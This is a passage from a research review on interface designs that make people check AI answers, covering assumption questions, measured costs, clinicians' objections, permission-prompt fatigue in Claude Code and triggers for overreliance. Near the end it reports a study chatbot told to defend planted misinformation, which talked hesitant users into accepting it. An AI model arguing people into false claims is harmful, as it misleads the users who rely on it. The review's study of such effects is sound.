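No one can write questions by hand for every reasoning trace, so a product would need a model to write them. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both the plans and the assumption questions. For each step, they told it to state the underlying assumption and add one distractor. For example, one step for the library notice was to keep it short and its tone friendly. The assumption was that such a tone suits a wide range of readers, and the distractor was that readers prefer bureaucratic language.

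Users can easily tell that the first option is the intended one, and it makes the step sound sensible. This is harmless when the step is correct, but when it is wrong, ticking a plausible justification gives the user a reason to accept it. A model could avoid this by stating when a step would fail, such as "This works only if most reviews are positive", and asking the user to check the source.

A question can also repeat the mistake it is meant to expose. The arithmetic in "Why does removing $40 bring the coat back to $200?" is correct, but the question directs attention away from the real problem: the discount should be $48, not $40. A model that has not detected its error could easily write this question. Using a different model may help, but two models can make the same mistake.

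Choosing which step to ask about is even harder. Suppose a trace has 30 steps, one of them is incorrect, and the software asks about three. If it chooses the three at random, it has a 10 percent chance of including the incorrect one. If a question about the incorrect step raises the share of users who correct the answer by 40 percentage points, the average gain is only 4 points. If the software asked about the incorrect step half the time, the average gain would be 20 points.

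An AI that is right 95 percent of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. At that ratio, the 4-point gain would disappear if the questions led users to abandon about 2 in every 1,000 right answers, and the 20-point gain would disappear if they abandoned about 1 in 100. Du and colleagues found that AI judges were poor at identifying the steps that mattered in a trace, so designers can't assume that a model will choose the right steps to ask about.

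If the software has high confidence that a step is wrong, it may be better to mark the step directly, like the colored paths in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A question makes more sense when confidence is lower, because the user can answer it and find that the step is fine. Danry and colleagues' result suggests that the question form itself has some advantage, but their experiment included no false alarms from the AI.

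Researchers could plant errors in reasoning traces and have a model choose doubtful steps without telling it where the errors are. One group of users would see a statement that the chosen step may be wrong, another would answer a question about the same step, and a third would see the trace alone. Some of the chosen steps would be sound, as they would be in practice, so the results would show whether questions help people find mistakes or only make them doubt any step they are asked about.

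## Interviews, ratings and usage records on effort, dislike and abandonment

A forcing design can take up people's time, make a task feel harder, annoy users or drive them away, and it can have some of these effects without the others. Students took much longer with Lead-and-Reveal but didn't rate the task as more demanding. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full trace took longer but enjoyed the interaction more.

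Each cost needs its own kind of study.

| Cost | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Logs from a controlled experiment | Paid participants may work faster or slower than customers |
| Felt effort | A questionnaire straight after the task | People judge their own effort imperfectly |
| Dislike | Ratings, interviews, or a choice between two interfaces | First impressions may not last |
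| Abandonment | Usage records from people who are free to leave | Needs weeks of data and a comparison group |

A low effort rating is hard to interpret, because it could mean that a design is easy to use or that people ignored it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure how much people were thinking. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, found no simple way to do this. Recording brain activity or pupil size takes equipment and expertise, and most existing questionnaires are about studying for a course. Fischer and Schraffenberger suggest items for a new questionnaire but have not yet tested it.

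### Eye doctors who can't spare the time

The most detailed objections from professionals come from eight ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, studied how these doctors screen diabetes patients for retinal damage. They must review ten photographs per patient within an hour of receiving them, while the patient waits. An AI system colors the edges of each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it detects.

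The researchers interviewed seven of the doctors and watched three of them work for about four hours each. When the software labeled all of a patient's photographs green, doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each one instead of 15, saving about 100 seconds per patient. This is risky because green means only that the software found no signs of one disease. One doctor remembered it giving a green label to an eye with a large tumor, which it was not built to detect.

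The researchers then showed six doctors, five of them from the first group, a prototype with three features:

- **Hear the story first** hid the AI's labels until the doctor had entered a diagnosis, as in a commit-first design.
- **Decision justification** asked doctors who had found something abnormal to write down their reasons before seeing the AI's assessment.
- **Consider the opposite** showed the AI's markings when it had found a lesion and the doctor had not.

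Two doctors who relied on the colors objected to losing them. One said she would have to "analyse every image as new". The other four didn't mind, because they ignored the colors or looked at the original photographs first. Doctors objected to writing down their reasons because it took time and repeated what they already put in the patient's record.

Four of the six thought "consider the opposite" would be the most useful for catching details they had missed. Five said the prototype seemed to be fact-checking them. Three of them liked the idea, but the other two didn't trust the software enough to want its corrections, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive.

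Three of the six doctors expected the features to improve accuracy but slow down diagnosis. The other three didn't think their diagnoses could get any more accurate. All six thought the features would be useful for training inexperienced colleagues.

These are predictions from a one-hour session, and Bach and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy. Diagnosing first did not clearly slow the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, but they had to check every image in full either way. The fear of delay is easier to understand at Aalborg, where a doctor can now move quickly through a set of green photographs. But a doctor might have noticed the tumor in the ten seconds saved on each photograph, so a design that restores the check has to use at least some of that time.

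### What readers want from a long trace

People who read reasoning traces have similar complaints about time. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of nine users of reasoning models. The participants had to understand an example trace, find its faulty steps and work out what had caused the errors. Eight said they read traces sometimes or often, but the researchers had chosen people who knew these models well.

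The nine participants varied in which parts of the trace they read. Some checked whether the initial plan made sense, some looked for key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several found the trace too long and repetitive. Four couldn't connect its premises to its conclusions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to branching and self-correction in the traces. Participants also searched the web or compared the steps with what they already knew, and a measure of reading time alone would not include this work.

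In *ReTrace* (2025), all four experts who tried prototypes for displaying reasoning traces started with summaries or other high-level information and then narrowed their search. Three described the raw trace as mentally demanding. Forcing everyone to read from top to bottom would therefore interfere with how some careful readers already work. An interface could instead open with a summary and link each sentence to the steps behind it, so that readers can still find a mistake that the summary leaves out.

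Even people who value the reasoning don't want to read it every time. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a tool that displays a model's reasoning as an editable tree. One participant had always wanted to edit a model's reasoning, while others didn't think they needed to see the steps. Another read much of the reasoning but said this "might not be practical" in every case. Most wanted to double-check the reasoning when asking for advice about their own lives. Using the tool made seven participants feel more cautious about the final answer and seven feel less cautious.

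### How often people open hidden material

Showing the reasoning only on request lets people decide when reading it is worth the effort, but its value depends on how often they open it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published figures on this for their chat products. The closest records are of how often people open lists of sources and hidden advice.

In *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with a chatbot that cited web pages. One group had to click a button to see the full list of sources, although numbered citations remained visible in the text. Another group saw the sources in a sidebar.

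| Average per person | List behind a button | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Times the pointer passed over a source card | 5.5 | 33.1 |
| Clicks on citations in the text | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Times they opened a source to read | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Time spent reading sources | 69 seconds | 52 seconds |

Hiding the list reduced quick glances but not reading. This is mildly encouraging for on-demand display, but the participants had unusually good reasons to click, since they had to cite at least four sources and had watched a video showing how to open them. Reading time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 136 seconds in the group with the button, so a minority who read for a long time probably accounts for much of the average. Even that average is small for sessions that typically lasted 23 minutes.

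Some people are also more willing to click than others. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues sometimes hid an AI's recommendation and explanation behind a button. People with high need for cognition opened them 52 percent of the time. Those with low need for cognition did so 21 percent of the time, so they made most of these decisions without the AI's help.

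### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run commands on the user's computer and traditionally asked for permission first. Usage records in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show that users approved 97 percent of these repeated prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

The 97 percent approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, because most commands are safe to approve. A user may also reject a plan out of preference, without having found a mistake. Still, the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a request covering a substantial piece of work than to one of dozens of small ones.

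A controlled study gives stronger evidence that people were not reading. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Testers knew they were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who had seen 50 or more prompts may also have differed in other ways from those who had seen only a few.

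Many users get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62 percent had used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A company that tracked only lost customers would miss this form of abandonment, because these users stopped using the safety feature but kept using the product.

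More experienced users also seem to skip approvals more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Habit may explain the difference, but people may also have learned that the tool is reliable, and those who distrusted it may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

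These figures concern commands, not reasoning, and Anthropic published the 2026 data to justify replacing most of the prompts. They are still a warning for any design that puts the same button in front of every answer. Hospital prescribing software has had the same problem for longer, with doctors often overriding its safety alerts. Like the 97 percent figure, an override rate is informative only if someone also judges how many alerts deserved attention.

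### Whether users would leave

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, thinks consumers "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when those demands improve their decisions. He expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to be more tolerant. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes this as his opinion and cites no usage data. The ophthalmologists give some reason to doubt that professionals are more tolerant, since they were unwilling to spend more time per patient despite the high stakes.

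The main forcing experiments can't show whether customers would put up with forcing, because their participants were paid to stay. A field trial would have to randomly assign real customers to an interface with or without forcing and follow them for several weeks. It should record separately whether they switch off the feature, use the product less or stop using it.

The trial's results would also need to include people who stop using the product. Suppose 100 customers each see 10 wrong answers a month and accept an average of 8 with the ordinary interface and 6.5 with forcing. Forcing would cut the total accepted from 800 to 650. But if 30 customers moved to a similar product without forcing and accepted 8 each there, the total would be 695, and the benefit would shrink by almost a third. A company that looked only at its remaining customers would still report the full improvement.

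### Choosing the right moment to intervene

The obvious way to reduce all four costs is to force people to think only when doing so is likely to help. Srinivasan and Thomason used users' ratings of trust to decide when to do this. In their 2024 study, Buçinca and colleagues had software learn from earlier decisions which kind of help to give.

Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as a set with Pilates for someone who wanted to become more flexible. The software offered either no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers first gave 142 people a random mix of these and recorded their answers.

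They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest reward. The reward for each decision was

(1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*.

Here *p* is 1 if the person answered correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later answered an unaided question on the same topic correctly. The reward counts only immediate accuracy when *λ* is 0 and only learning when it is 1. The software distinguished 64 situations based on the topic, the person's need for cognition, two measures of their knowledge, and whether the AI was right. When set to maximize accuracy, it chose whichever kind of help had led to the most correct answers in that situation.

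The researchers tested the resulting rules on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, people were significantly more accurate with the rules designed for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the smaller experiment, participants with high need for cognition got 75 percent right, compared with 71.4 percent for the AI and 59 percent for people alone. In the larger one, participants with low need for cognition got 77 percent right, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI. Learning was harder to improve. The rules designed to increase it showed one advantage in the smaller experiment that did not recur in the larger one.

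Improving accuracy did not appear to make the task less pleasant. In the larger experiment, ratings of enjoyment, mental demand and trust did not differ significantly among the six ways of providing help.

A separate result from the larger experiment counts against withholding the AI's answer. People with low need for cognition overrelied more when they always saw an explanation without a recommendation than when they saw both (p = 0.04), although they also learned more. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was a true but unhelpful fact, for example that running is intense exercise when the person wanted flexibility. Participants may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing, so more thinking does not always mean less overreliance.

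The improvement in accuracy depended on the researchers telling the software whether the AI was right on each question. No real product has this information, and the researchers describe the simplification as unrealistic. The software learned mainly to give help when the AI was right and withhold it when the AI was wrong. But each question had only two options, so software with this information could work out the correct answer without the person. The results show how well adaptive support could work with a perfect error detector, and a real confidence score would do worse.

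### What an imperfect trigger could achieve

An imperfect trigger for a forcing step could still be useful. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and its confidence score flags 30 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. For simplicity, suppose also that users would correct none of the errors without a forcing step. The step takes 30 seconds, leads users to correct 30 percent of the wrong answers it is applied to, and makes them abandon 1 percent of the right ones.

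| | Step on every answer | Step on flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 1,000 | 125 |
| Extra time | 8 hours 20 minutes | About 1 hour |
| Wrong answers corrected | 15 | 9 |
| Right answers abandoned | 9.5 | About 1 |
| Net gain in correct answers | 5.5 | About 8 |

With these invented figures, the selective version corrects fewer errors but produces more correct answers overall, in an eighth of the time.

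But people may treat an unflagged answer as approved, just as the ophthalmologists sped through green photographs. The trigger in this example misses 20 wrong answers. If users would normally correct a fifth of those but stopped checking unflagged answers, they would miss four more errors, and half the net gain would disappear. Researchers testing a selective design should therefore measure how users handle both unflagged and flagged answers.

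Claude Code's auto mode decides which commands to block mainly by their possible harm. A separate program checks each command and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. Claude then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. In the study with 1,053 testers, this program blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. That supports using software to choose which commands people review, but it doesn't show that people review each command more carefully when they see fewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

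For ordinary answers, stakes may be easier to detect than errors. Software can recognize a drug dose or a large payment without knowing whether the AI got it right. A trigger based on stakes would still interrupt people for many correct answers, but it would do so where a mistake does the most harm. Buçinca and colleagues did not vary the stakes, so their results don't show how well such a trigger would work.

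Another possibility is to watch for signs that a user has stopped checking. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave planted misinformation. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarized an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers found five patterns linked to how much of the misinformation ended up in people's work:

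- **Copying and pasting.** In the trip task, people who overrelied heavily pasted text five or six times a minute, usually without editing it. People who overrelied little did so one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- **Reading the task first.** People who overrelied little often studied the instructions or article before using the chatbot.
- **Returning to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, people who overrelied heavily went back to its reply for each item, while others read the reply and then ranked the items themselves.
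- **Editing.** People who overrelied little made small changes at particular points in the text, while others moved whole blocks.
- **Hesitating.** Some people who overrelied heavily paused, asked the chatbot about a doubtful claim and then accepted its answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest using these patterns to trigger checks, such as highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes a long passage. They did not test these triggers, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so rapid copying may partly reflect time pressure. A trigger based on copying would also interrupt people who had already checked the text.

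The hesitating users are harder to design for because they had already done what a forcing design is meant to encourage. One told the chatbot why they disagreed with its ranking, but reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had instructed the model to defend its false claims, and a model without that instruction might have corrected the mistake. For users like these, a link to an independent source would probably help more than another pause.
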